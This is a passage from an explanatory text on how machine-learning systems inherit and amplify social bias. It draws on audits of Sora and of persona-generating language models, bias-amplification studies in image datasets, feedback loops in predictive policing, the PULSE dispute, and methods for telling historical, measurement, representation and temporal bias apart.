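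These figures resemble the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found for word embeddings, and historical bias would produce such a pattern. But a high correlation only means that the occupations come in a similar order, so it does not show whether Sora copies the real proportions or exaggerates them. Nor can the scores be converted into percentages. For doctors, engineers and software developers, human judges saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos, yet the scores indicated only a small to medium association with men. Sun and colleagues think that work clothes distorted the measurement. Nadeem and colleagues, using a different prompt, had found the doctors "somewhat balanced", so the prompt's wording may also matter.

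Sun and colleagues also found that videos of European Americans were closer to videos made from pleasant words, such as "love" and "friend", than videos of African Americans were. No employment figures could justify this association. It may come from how people portray the two groups online, which would make it historical bias, like the stereotypes in word embeddings. Part of it may also come from CLIP, which was trained on online images.

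Asking for unbiased output did not reliably reduce bias. When Sun and colleagues added this instruction to the prompts, the videos showed more women and Black people, regardless of the starting balance. This brought occupations associated with men or white people closer to balance, but it strengthened the association of nurses with women and of janitors with Black people. These results may not apply to Sora 2, which OpenAI has since released.

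A video generator can pick up bias from images as well as videos. Some developers improve a generator by having people choose the better of two images, training a second model to predict their choices, and adjusting the generator to score well with that model. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced bias through these steps. The choices in two widely used collections strongly favoured images of white people, and the models trained on them amplified this preference and passed it on to the video generator. The adjustment also made a person's apparent sex and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, which made stereotyped portrayals more stable.

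Cai and colleagues compared the same generator before and after the adjustment, so their study is better evidence of a cause than the Sora audits. Its main weakness is its reliance on three image-reading models, which had to label everyone in the videos as a man or a woman and as one of seven ethnicities. A majority vote among the models reduces random mistakes, but not those they share.

If people preferred images of white subjects for reasons unrelated to quality, their choices were a poor measure of quality, which is measurement bias. If the collections contained few good images of anyone else, the problem is representation bias. Either way, the bias comes from collections of still images, so a more balanced set of training videos would not correct it.

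## How training reproduces or enlarges a bias in the data

Cai and colleagues found that models trained on people's choices between images strengthened the preference for white faces in those choices. Training can also reproduce a pattern at the strength it had in the data. Whether a pattern is strengthened or only reproduced often depends on the last step, when a model turns what it has learned into an answer.

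### Copying the frequencies

imSitu is a collection of photographs with labels for what people are doing. Among its training pictures of cooking, 67 per cent show a woman as the cook and 33 per cent show a man. Suppose a model has to state the probability $q$ that the cook is a woman, and the picture gives no clue. A common loss function, log loss, charges $-\ln q$ when the cook is a woman and $-\ln(1-q)$ when the cook is a man, so the average loss is

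$$L(q) = -0.67\ln q \;-\; 0.33\ln(1-q).$$

Suppose 67% of a set of pictures show women, and the model gives every picture the same probability $q$ of showing a woman. The average cross-entropy loss is lowest where $0.67/q = 0.33/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.67$. Squared error gives the same answer. Over 1,000 such pictures, the model's probabilities add up to 670 women, as in the data.

The model copies this figure whether women do most of the cooking or photographers prefer to picture them at the stove.

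### Choosing the likeliest answer

Many programs have to give one answer instead of a probability. If the pictures give no clue, answering "woman" every time is the most accurate strategy. It is right for 67 per cent of pictures, but it raises the share of women from 67 per cent in the data to 100 per cent in the predictions. Answering at random in proportion to the data would keep the share at 67 per cent, but it would be right only about 56 per cent of the time ($0.67^2 + 0.33^2$).

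Clues in the picture change the result. Without them, the odds favour a woman by about 2 to 1, so the model should answer "man" only if the clues are more than twice as likely to appear with a male cook as with a female one. The table assumes a clue that is equally reliable for both sexes.

| How often the clue is right | Most accurate rule | Women in the predictions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
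| 50% (no information) | Always "woman" | 100% | 67% |
| 60% | Always "woman" | 100% | 67% |
| 80% | Follow the clue | 60% | 80% |
| 100% | Follow the clue | 67% | 100% |

In the third row, the share of women is lower than in the data because there are more women who could be mistaken for men than the reverse. Choosing the most likely answer therefore doesn't always amplify a bias. The risk of amplification is greatest when the evidence is weak and the data are lopsided.

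Making decisions with a cutoff can also enlarge a difference in the data. In the earlier example, the lender's cutoff turned a 10-percentage-point difference in default rates into a 100-percentage-point difference in approval rates.

### Measuring amplification in photographs

The term "bias amplification" comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), according to the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024). Zhao and colleagues trained a model on imSitu to name the activity in a picture and the people taking part. Women made up 67 per cent of cooks in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the model's predictions for new ones.

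Across 212 activities, the majority sex's share rose by 5 percentage points on average. The rise was 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already made up at least 70 per cent. Only 46 per cent of the activities showed amplification, so cooking was not typical. In COCO, another image collection, the average rise over 66 kinds of object was 3.6 points. The imSitu model identified both the activity and a participant correctly only about 24 per cent of the time, so it must often have predicted from little visual evidence.

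Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions without retraining the model. They brought the ratio of men to women for each activity or object, measured across the test set, to within 5 points of its training value. Average amplification fell from 4.2 to 2.5 points for imSitu and from 4.0 to 2.1 for COCO, and accuracy hardly changed.

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) removed nearly all of the amplification in COCO with an even simpler change. The model had labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men, although only 71.2 per cent were. When they moved the cutoff so that the model predicted the right number of men overall, amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1, so most of what the original measure had recorded came from the cutoff.

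They also found that the measure could get the direction of a bias wrong. Men appear in 56 per cent of COCO's pictures of ovens, so the measure treats ovens as a male object. But men make up about 71 per cent of the people in the collection, so ovens appear with women more often than expected. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

Another flaw was that the measure mixed two kinds of error. Let $A$ be the person's group, $T$ the presence of an object, and a hat mark the model's prediction. Wang and Russakovsky measure separately

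$$P(\hat T = 1 \mid A = a) - P(T = 1 \mid A = a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\hat A = a \mid T = 1) - P(A = a \mid T = 1).$$

A person's sex can bias a model's guess about the object in a picture, and the object can bias its guess about the person's sex. In one example, men appeared in 70 per cent of the pictures with keyboards and 83 per cent of those in which the model predicted a keyboard. Yet the model predicted keyboards in too few pictures of men. The error was in its guesses about sex, because it labelled the person a man in 78 per cent of the pictures that contained a keyboard. A developer who doesn't need to predict sex could avoid this error by not predicting it.

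A model that does not amplify bias may still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They found almost no amplification at nearly every cutoff, but the tool's false positive rates differed greatly between two racial groups. Matching the training data is a poor goal when the labels come from arrest records.

Amplification scores also vary by chance. When the researchers trained the same model several times from different random starting points, accuracy stayed about the same but amplification fluctuated. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

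### When one model widens an error gap

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term for errors instead of predicted shares. They compare a single model $\hat f$, trained on two groups together, with separate models $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ for each group. If $R_s$ is the expected error on group $s$, the amplification is

$$\frac{\big|R_2(\hat f) - R_1(\hat f)\big|}{\big|R_2(\hat f_2) - R_1(\hat f_1)\big|}.$$

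Suppose the separate models have errors of 10 and 12, and the joint model has errors of 10 and 16. The gap grows from 2 to 6, so the ratio is 3. Any ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

The theory covers ridge regression, which fits a linear formula and penalises large weights. Applying a random transformation to the features makes it possible to vary the number of adjustable parameters, a rough stand-in for the size of a neural network. In this setting, a joint model could amplify the gap even with equally large groups and no misleading cues, when the groups needed somewhat different formulas. The table gives the general pattern.

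| Conditions | Effect on the error gap |
|---|---|
| Strong penalty or short training | Little change |
| Fewer parameters than examples, weak penalty or long training | Usually smaller |
| More parameters than examples, weak penalty or long training | Usually larger |
| Many parameters, and about as many features as examples | Sometimes much larger |

A developer may be able to limit bias amplification by stopping training earlier or raising the regularization penalty. Subramonian and colleagues suggest trying several settings and comparing the overall error and the gap in error between groups for each.

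An experiment tested one prediction on a neural network, using handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. In the training data, 5 per cent of the red digits and 25 per cent of the green ones were given wrong labels. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. Training one network on both colours reduced this gap, and the network did about equally well on each colour because it could learn from the cleaner red labels.

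The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data and a linear model, and the researchers warn that other kinds of amplification may occur in nonlinear networks. The theory is more useful for identifying conditions to check than for predicting the size of the gap in a modern system.

### Easy cues

A model can also pick up a cue that is easy to detect and happens to be correlated with a group. Wang and Russakovsky describe 80 pictures in which the task is to recognise painting:

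| | Painting | Not painting |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 10 |
| Men | 10 | 30 |

Suppose the model distinguishes women from men easily but detects paintbrushes poorly. The rule "women paint and men don't" is right for 60 of the 80 pictures, so empirical risk minimisation will favour it until training finds a more accurate one. In the data, 75 per cent of the women and 25 per cent of the men are painting, but the model predicts that all of the women and none of the men are. It misclassifies only the women who aren't painting and the men who are, so its accuracy is 75 per cent for both sexes and a comparison of overall error rates would show no gap.

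To test which cues a model used, Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in COCO's photographs and retrained the model. When less of the person was visible, the model relied more on objects to guess the person's sex. Bias amplification from objects to sex rose from 2.7 points with the original pictures to 4.9 with the people fully hidden. In the other direction, where sex affects the guess about objects, amplification fell from 0.1 to −0.5.

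A similar trade-off appeared in Equalizer, a captioning model that other researchers built to use words such as "man" and "woman" correctly. An ordinary model described one picture as a man and a baby elephant standing in water. Equalizer correctly called the person a woman but described her as wearing a bikini. Wang and Russakovsky found that the scene had less effect on Equalizer's guesses about a person's sex, but that for some objects, the person's sex had more effect on the rest of the caption.

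Models can also learn easy cues that are not about people. Subramonian and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that worked only on X-rays from certain hospitals. They suggest that large models may discover more of these shortcuts as training continues, and that the shortcuts may serve one group better than another. In their theory, irrelevant features that varied only within the minority group could leave a difference in errors between groups, even in a larger model.

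### From pretraining to the adapted model

Developers often take a language model that someone else has pretrained on a vast amount of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Even if an employer fine-tunes a model on carefully chosen job applications, the model might keep associations it learned from web text during pretraining.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call this idea the bias transfer hypothesis. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model might not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data was more promising. But pretraining still mattered, since merely changing how often groups and outcomes occurred together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective when the model had been pretrained. By contrast, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues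 (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had earlier considered treating the pretrained model a promising way to reduce bias in the models that developers later build from it.

The two studies together suggest that a developer cannot judge an adapted model from either its pretrained version or its fine-tuning data alone. Both studies predate today's chat models, which go through several further stages of training.

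*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines those stages. The researchers gave a model profiles that listed a person's occupation and education, and in one setting let it choose the person's gender. For nearly all of 84 occupations, the base model, which had not been fine-tuned, assumed a higher share of women than in US labour statistics. Pretraining therefore did not simply reproduce the real proportions, and in jobs that mostly employ men, the error ran against the stereotype.

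### Predictions that become new data

Biased predictions can affect the data used to train the next model. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find more crime where they patrol, and their reports become new crime records.

In the study's model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

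Let $x$ be area A's share of the balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. Area A's expected share of new balls is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}.$$

Suppose the chances are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and the urn starts evenly split. Area A supplies 47.6 per cent of new records at first, and if its share of the urn falls to that level, it supplies only 45.2 per cent. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100 per cent, although its crime rate is only slightly higher. If the rates are equal, the shares settle at a level that depends on the starting records and chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely.

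They also ran simulations based on Oakland, California. Estimated drug use in the two areas with the most past records would justify sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it, even though the researchers assumed that those reports reflected the true crime rates.

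Their remedy is to discard records from each area in proportion to how often police visit it. If officers go to A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent of the time, the software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those in B. The expected number of remaining records is then $0.9 \times 0.1 \times \lambda_A$ for A and $0.1 \times 0.9 \times \lambda_B$ for B, which gives the correct ratio of $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program, this brought the predictions close to the right level on average, but they remained noisy.

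These results show how a loop can arise, but they do not measure the harm one has done in a real city. They also depend on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers overlook offences in one area and record them in another, discarding records may not correct the error. The lender that made no loans to group B for five years is in a more extreme version of the same loop.

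Generated text can create a similar loop when it becomes training data, which Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot called a "fairness feedback loop" in 2024. Suppose a model has learned from stories in which two-thirds of cooks are women. If it chooses words at random in proportion to the probabilities it learned, a model trained on its stories will learn about the same share. But developers often lower a setting called "temperature", which makes likely words even more likely. A temperature of one half squares the odds, so 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1 and the share of women rises to 80 per cent. A model trained on those stories and used in the same way would produce 94 per cent, and the next one more than 99 per cent.

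*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested repeated training of this kind with Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled by occupation. Differences between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs that a model was deteriorating, and even while the model became better at predicting text by the standard measure. The effect was strongest when each model trained on its own output.

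### The PULSE dispute

In June 2020 a program called PULSE turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. PULSE uses StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, to find a face that matches the blurred photograph when reduced to the same resolution. Many different faces can match because the blur has removed the details that distinguish them.

According to The Gradient, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces. He argued that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. PULSE's creators also blamed the training data. After they trained the system on a more diverse collection, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 per cent, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*.

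Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias", in a post preserved by the AI Incident Database. Other researchers argued that the choice of loss function and search method also mattered. The artist Mario Klingemann supported this view by using the same StyleGAN model with a different search, which started from several random points and produced more varied faces from the same blurred picture of Obama.

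LeCun replied that he had not meant data were the only cause. He said features, model design, the training objective and deployment could also cause bias, but maintained that data were the main cause in modern systems. He recommended showing the model equal numbers of examples from each category during training. A critic answered that this was itself a choice about the algorithm. The dispute was therefore partly about what counts as data rather than algorithm, and partly about whether blaming data lets designers avoid responsibility.

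Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested the technical question by keeping the data fixed and changing the reconstruction rule. They trained a generator on pictures of which 80 per cent showed dogs and 20 per cent cats. Suppose a blurred picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that it shows a dog is still

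$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3},$$

so a rule that always picks the likelier animal will produce a dog. The alternative, posterior sampling, picks at random according to the probabilities. It would produce a dog two-thirds of the time and a cat one-third.

The researchers applied both PULSE and posterior sampling to pictures of only 8 by 8 pixels. They repeated the test with a generator trained on pictures that were 80 per cent cats. In each test, the test pictures had the same proportion of cats as the training data.

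| Training data | Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

The data determined which animal PULSE favoured, as LeCun's argument implies, but how much of the minority disappeared depended on the reconstruction rule. With the first generator, cats made up 20 per cent of the originals, 5 per cent of PULSE's reconstructions and 18 per cent of those from posterior sampling. Posterior sampling was modestly less accurate, with 129 errors to PULSE's 111.

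Posterior sampling balances the number of errors in each direction, because the true animal and the sampled one are independent draws from the same probabilities. It does not balance the error rates, and it turned 56 per cent of cats into dogs but only 12 per cent of dogs into cats. Jalal and colleagues prove that if one group is a majority and the blur makes the groups hard to tell apart, no method can represent both groups correctly at the same rate and also keep their shares unchanged.

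A developer can equalise the error rates of two groups by giving the groups equal weight in training, much as LeCun recommended, and then using posterior sampling. When the groups are of people, the developer must decide which groups to count. Jalal and colleagues show that a method that equalises the rates for white and Asian people cannot generally also equalise them for white, South Asian and East Asian people.

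The animal experiment is stronger evidence than the researchers' comparison on human faces, including Obama's, because the two methods used different generators in the face comparison. It supports Gebru's point that data alone do not explain the result, but it does not show that data were unimportant. Neither method can recover the real face from a blurred photograph, because blurring removed the details.

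### Personas for 41 occupations

Language models also have to choose a character's sex and race when a user doesn't specify them. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of US workers in 41 occupations. For each occupation, they collected 1,000 profiles from DeepSeek and 10,000 from each of the other models, then compared the results with US labour statistics for 2023.

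In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99 per cent the same gender, and Gemini 89 per cent. This resembles the cooking example, in which the most likely answer replaces the whole distribution.

The repeated answer was not always the stereotypical one. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the real majority gender, and in 20 of these it made women the majority. Women are 23 per cent of US chefs but were a majority of the chefs in all four models. Gemini made 85 per cent of software developers and 78 per cent of engineers women, compared with 20 and 15 per cent in the labour statistics. But the models exaggerated men's share of jobs such as truck driver, electrician and construction worker.

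The audit gives no reliable overall figure for women's representation. In one regression that pooled the models, women were 6 percentage points below their real share in a typical occupation. In separate regressions for each model, they were 7 to 11 points above it in three models and 8 points below it in Gemini. The results for individual occupations are more informative.

Race followed a different pattern. Averaged across occupations and models, the shares differed from the labour statistics as follows:

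| Group | Difference in share |
|---|---|
| White | −31 points |
| Black | −9 points |
| Hispanic | +17 points |
| Asian | +12 points |

Black workers almost disappeared from many occupations in the models' output because their real share was small. Some stereotypes became nearly universal. Gemini, which otherwise came closest to real racial variety, made 99.9 per cent of housekeepers and 96 per cent of cooks Hispanic.

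The models ranked occupations by salary in roughly the same order as the labour statistics, but three of the four typically gave men and women in the same occupation identical pay. The real median gap in the occupations with enough data was $7,592 in men's favour. A model can therefore copy one pattern, exaggerate another and remove a third within the same set of profiles.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that safety training caused some of the reversals, and note that Gemini's results fit reports of efforts to make its output more diverse. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the models before and after such training. The base model that assumed too many women in nearly every occupation had not been fine-tuned, so pretraining may also contribute. The audit used only one prompt, and newer models have replaced several of those it tested.

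Labour statistics are also a different benchmark from the training data, which the researchers could not examine. Wang and Russakovsky showed how the choice of benchmark affects the result using FitBERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They measured how strongly it linked occupations with "he" or "she" and compared the same answers with three benchmarks. The amplification score was 0.14 against an even split and 0.04 against Wikipedia, part of the model's training text, but −0.13 against US labour statistics. The model therefore slightly exaggerated the gender associations in Wikipedia but understated the gender divisions in the workforce. Some of the exaggeration in the personas may also come from what people write about jobs, which the models could have copied accurately.

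## Telling the biases apart in a dataset

The researchers who audited language models could not examine the training data, so they compared the models' output with labour statistics. Access to the data would have answered some of their questions, but it often can't settle how a bias arose, because the same figures can have very different histories. Suppose an employer keeps a file on skilled workers that gives these shares:

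| | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 50% |
| Women | 30% | 70% |

Assume that the figure for men is right and has not changed. Each of the following histories produces the figure for women.

- Historical bias: training courses turned women away for years. The file is accurate, and only 30 per cent of women are qualified.
- Measurement bias: 50 per cent of women are qualified, but the clerks who compiled the file missed two in five of them, which leaves 30 per cent.
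- Representation bias: 50 per cent of women are qualified, but qualified women entered the file at three sevenths the rate of everyone else. A fair sample would have 70 qualified women for every 70 unqualified ones, and the file has 30 for every 70.
- Temporal bias: the employer compiled the file ten years ago, when 30 per cent of women were qualified. The share is now 50 per cent.

The table has attribute bias in every case. If qualified is coded as 1 and unqualified as 0, the Wasserstein-1 distance between men and women is 0.2, whether the courses, the clerks, the sampling or the passage of time caused the gap. Attribute bias therefore describes a pattern in the data rather than its cause. It would also be present if fewer women had wanted the qualification.

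A model trained on the file is also the same under all four histories, because training uses only the file. It gives a woman a 30 per cent chance of being qualified. That is correct if the courses turned women away, but 20 percentage points too low under the other three histories.

### Why a larger file does not help

Suppose the file covers $n$ women and lists $k$ of them as qualified. Under each history, a woman in the file has a 30 per cent chance of a record that lists her as qualified, so the probability of the data is always

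$$\binom{n}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{\,n-k}.$$

By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. If a dataset is equally probable under measurement bias and historical bias, an analyst who thought measurement bias twice as likely before opening the file should still think so afterwards, even if the file has a million rows.

Several biases can also act together. Let $q$ be the share of women who were qualified when the employer compiled the file, $s$ the rate at which qualified women entered it relative to unqualified women, and $m$ the share of qualified women in the file whom the clerks missed. The share recorded as qualified is then

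$$\frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)}\,(1-m).$$

The formula has three unknowns, but the file gives only one number. If the courses turned away some women, so that $q$ is 0.4, and the clerks missed a quarter of those who qualified, the result is again 30 per cent.

More columns may not help either. Hardt, Price and Srebro demonstrate this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) with two invented accounts of how group membership relates to an outcome such as repaying a loan. Let $A$ be 1 for one group and −1 for the other. In one account, the groups repay at different rates, and a record of financial activity, $X_2$, is related to group only through repayment. The logarithm of the odds that a person repays is then $2A + 2X_2$, so the most accurate score uses group membership directly. In the other account, income, $X_3$, differs between the groups and alone determines the chance of repayment,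 and the logarithm of the odds is $2X_3$. They choose the distributions so that $X_3$ behaves exactly like $A + X_2$, which makes the two scores identical:

$$2A + 2X_2 = 2(A + X_2) = 2X_3.$$

In the first account, the lender profiles people by group; in the second, it judges them by income. Group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both accounts, so tests that use only these variables cannot distinguish the lenders. Hardt, Price and Srebro add that seeing the features would hardly help an analyst who did not know what they meant or how they arose.

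Other researchers have reached similar conclusions in more general settings. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) lists six desirable properties for a measure of unfair disparity, and uses two cases with the same observed distribution to prove that no measure based only on observed data can have all six. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) cites a theorem that observed data almost never determine what would have happened under different circumstances, such as whether a particular woman would have qualified if she had been a man.

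### Evidence from outside the file

The employer needs information from outside the file to tell the four histories apart. The next table gives the share of women who would appear qualified under each kind of evidence if only one bias is present and nothing else has changed.

| Evidence | Historical | Measurement | Representation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A census that reliably assesses all women today | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
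| A re-measurement of the women in the file, as they were at the time | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| A fresh random sample today, recorded in the old way | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| The latest of a series of dated records, collected and recorded in the old way | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

Separating all four histories takes at least three rows. Three are enough if one of them is the dated records, because only those distinguish representation bias from temporal bias. The checks may also be faulty. For example, a census that relied on the same clerks' register would repeat their omissions and make measurement bias look like historical bias.

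*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) mentions an easier check, comparing the proportion of women in a dataset with the proportion in the population. If the population has equal numbers of men and women, the history with representation bias leaves seven men in the file for every five women, so the check would flag a problem. But the same imbalance would arise if women had been less likely to enter the file whatever their qualifications, and then the 30 per cent would be accurate. The check would also miss the bias if the employer had evened out the numbers by adding unqualified women.

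A result of 30 per cent in every row means that the file is accurate and up to date. That would also be true if women had simply been less interested in the work, so the result does not establish historical bias. Suresh and Guttag write that recognising historical bias requires an understanding of how oppression has operated in a particular field over time. Here the relevant evidence would be the courses' admission rules and their records of rejected applicants. Even with that evidence, someone has to judge whether the employer should use the result of those rules to make decisions.

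Because the figures don't change how likely each bias is, an analyst has to rely largely on knowing how people made the dataset. Suresh and Guttag suggest some starting points. Labels that record human decisions, such as diagnoses or ratings of job applicants, often introduce measurement bias. Image collections gathered from the web tend to represent groups and places unequally. These patterns help an analyst decide which bias to check for first, but the analyst still has to confirm that the dataset has it.

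Measuring a gap again with better labels can correct its estimated size as well as its explanation. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examined a model that outlines structures in medical images and does worse on younger patients. The gap between age groups was 0.056 on the study's scale when measured with the ordinary labels, and 0.040 with a more reliable set. Faulty labels had therefore inflated the measured gap by 40 per cent, but most of it was real. The study also tested whether the model did worse on younger patients only because they included more of the difficult cases, and rejected that explanation.

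### Heart attacks and job applicants

Identifying the type of bias matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. In Suresh and Guttag's example, adding records of women improved a medical researcher's heart-attack model but left her co-worker's hiring model unchanged, because assessors had rated the added women with the same prejudice.

The employer's file would behave like the hiring data. If the clerks miss two in five qualified women, adding 10,000 more women recorded by the same clerks will leave the share at 30 per cent and make that wrong figure look more certain.

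More data also fails to cure some representation biases. If qualified women enter the file at three sevenths the normal rate, and the employer finds new women through the same channels, women's share again stays at 30 per cent. More data solved the medical researcher's problem because she had too few examples and the ones she added were sound.

Her success does not rule out a second problem. Suresh and Guttag point out that doctors misdiagnose or underdiagnose some conditions more often in certain groups, and that diagnoses that involve assessing pain differ by sex and race. If doctors at the hospital had overlooked some women's heart attacks, the old and new records would both label those women as healthy. The model could then get better at finding the heart attacks that doctors had recognised but remain poor at finding the others, and a test on the hospital's records would not reveal this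 failure.

The co-worker could also have made things worse. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that when labels are biased, increasing a vulnerable group's share of the training data can harm that group. It recommends that developers measure several kinds of bias in a dataset, publish the results with the data as a "data bias profile", and use the profile to choose a remedy. For labels, it suggests comparing several possible targets. That advice fits the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, where a second target revealed the problem with using costs. The employer can't make this comparison because its file has only one column that could serve as the target.

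### Datasets with a built-in bias

Researchers can avoid the problem of diagnosis by creating data and adding the bias themselves. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a program for this purpose that he and four colleagues first published in 2023 as *Bias on Demand*. It generates invented people who belong to one of two groups, with $A = 1$ for the disadvantaged group. Each person has resources $R$, such as a salary, and an outcome that depends on them, such as whether the person repays a loan. Leaving out some details, the two main biases in salary are

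$$R = N - \beta_h A \quad\text{(historical)}, \qquad\qquad P = R - \beta_m A + \text{noise} \quad\text{(measurement)}.$$

Here $N$ is random variation between people, and $P$ is the salary on record when it differs from the real one. Historical bias lowers the disadvantaged group's real salaries, so its members repay less often. Measurement bias lowers only the salary on record, so the group repays as often as before. For representation bias, the program leaves out part of the disadvantaged group and keeps its members with lower salaries. The equations do not include temporal bias.

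The two equations suggest a clue that an analyst could look for in real data. If a bank understates women's salaries but records repayments correctly, women will repay more often than men with the same recorded salary. If the salaries are accurate, women and men with the same salary should repay equally often. The employer's file has no second column to compare against in this way. Where a file does have one, the analyst has to assume that the column is accurate and that women and men with the same real salary behave alike.

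Baumann and his colleagues trained models on such data and examined the effect of leaving group membership out of the inputs. They used admission test scores for biased features and loan repayment for biased labels.

| Built-in bias | Effect of hiding the group |
|---|---|
| Historical, in test scores | None, because the scores already reflect the group |
| Measurement, in test scores | Lower accuracy and new gaps between groups |
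| Historical, in repayment | Equal selection rates |
| Measurement, in repayment | No unfairness when judged by true repayment |

In the second row, where a test understates one group's ability by 50 points, only a model that knows who belongs to the group can learn to add the points back. In the last two rows, hiding the group prevents the model from learning the difference in recorded repayment because the remaining features do not differ between the groups. In real data, a proxy could reveal the group.

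Lee and colleagues used the same program to study a lender that makes decisions every quarter and learns from the results. They used invented applicants because a real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. One of the five lending strategies they compared also used estimated outcomes for refused applicants. It was among the best at limiting gaps between groups when the bias was in the repayment labels, but the worst when the bias was in recorded salaries, because its estimates relied on those salaries. No strategy did best under every bias, so a lender would have to know which bias its data had before choosing a strategy.

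The paper's evidence on cost is less clear. The main text reports little or no loss of profit from that strategy, but in the appendix's wider set of tests it is consistently the least profitable. The paper also describes the group coded 0 as disadvantaged, although its equations lower the scores of the group coded 1, so the direction of the gaps is hard to interpret.

### Writing the suspected bias into the training

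In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) ask developers to write the bias they suspect, and its strength, as rules with probabilities attached. One rule might be that 10 per cent of people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan are refused one. During training, a neural network predicts the true label, the rules convert that prediction into what the biased record would contain, and the computer compares the result with the actual record.

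For the employer's file, the rule would be that clerks miss 40 per cent of qualified women. If the network predicts that half of the women are qualified, the rule gives the share recorded as qualified as $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, which matches the file. After training, the developer removes the rule and keeps the network.

The program's rules for measurement bias and historical bias differ in what the label depends on. Under measurement bias, the label depends on the feature's true value, but the recorded value is distorted. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. To correct for this, the program makes a prediction for each possible true value and weights it by that value's probability. Under historical bias, the disadvantage is real and affects the label,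 as when discrimination lowers people's income and the lower income causes more of them to default. The program can apply the same correction when predicting, but the result then describes how people would fare without the discrimination.

The researchers tested the method on data from a version of Baumann's program modified to flip yes-or-no values instead of subtracting amounts. Baumann's team had deliberately given historical and measurement bias in labels separate settings, but the researchers merged them because the two are mathematically equivalent. This is the same problem as in the employer's file.

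When given the correct type and rate of bias, the method came close to the accuracy and selection-rate gap of a network trained on unbiased data. Other methods narrowed the gap but were less accurate. When the groups really differed, the method preserved the difference, while the others wrongly pushed the gap to zero. Small errors in the assumed bias rate worsened the results only slightly.

The method cannot work out the rate from the biased data alone. A rate of 40 per cent with half of the women qualified fits the employer's file perfectly, and so does a rate of zero with 30 per cent qualified. Adriaensen and colleagues accept that a network learning the rate and the labels together has no unique best answer, and leave that case aside. They propose checking a small part of the data against reliable labels instead. They calculate that 184 people whose true label is positive are enough to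 estimate how often the record labels such people negative, to within 10 percentage points and with 95 per cent confidence.

The check gives only a rough estimate. If it found a rate of 40 per cent among qualified women, the real rate could be from 30 to 50 per cent. The true share of qualified women would then lie between $0.3/0.7$ and $0.3/0.5$, or 43 and 60 per cent. The employer would have to check about four times as many women to halve the margin.

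### Real biases come without labels

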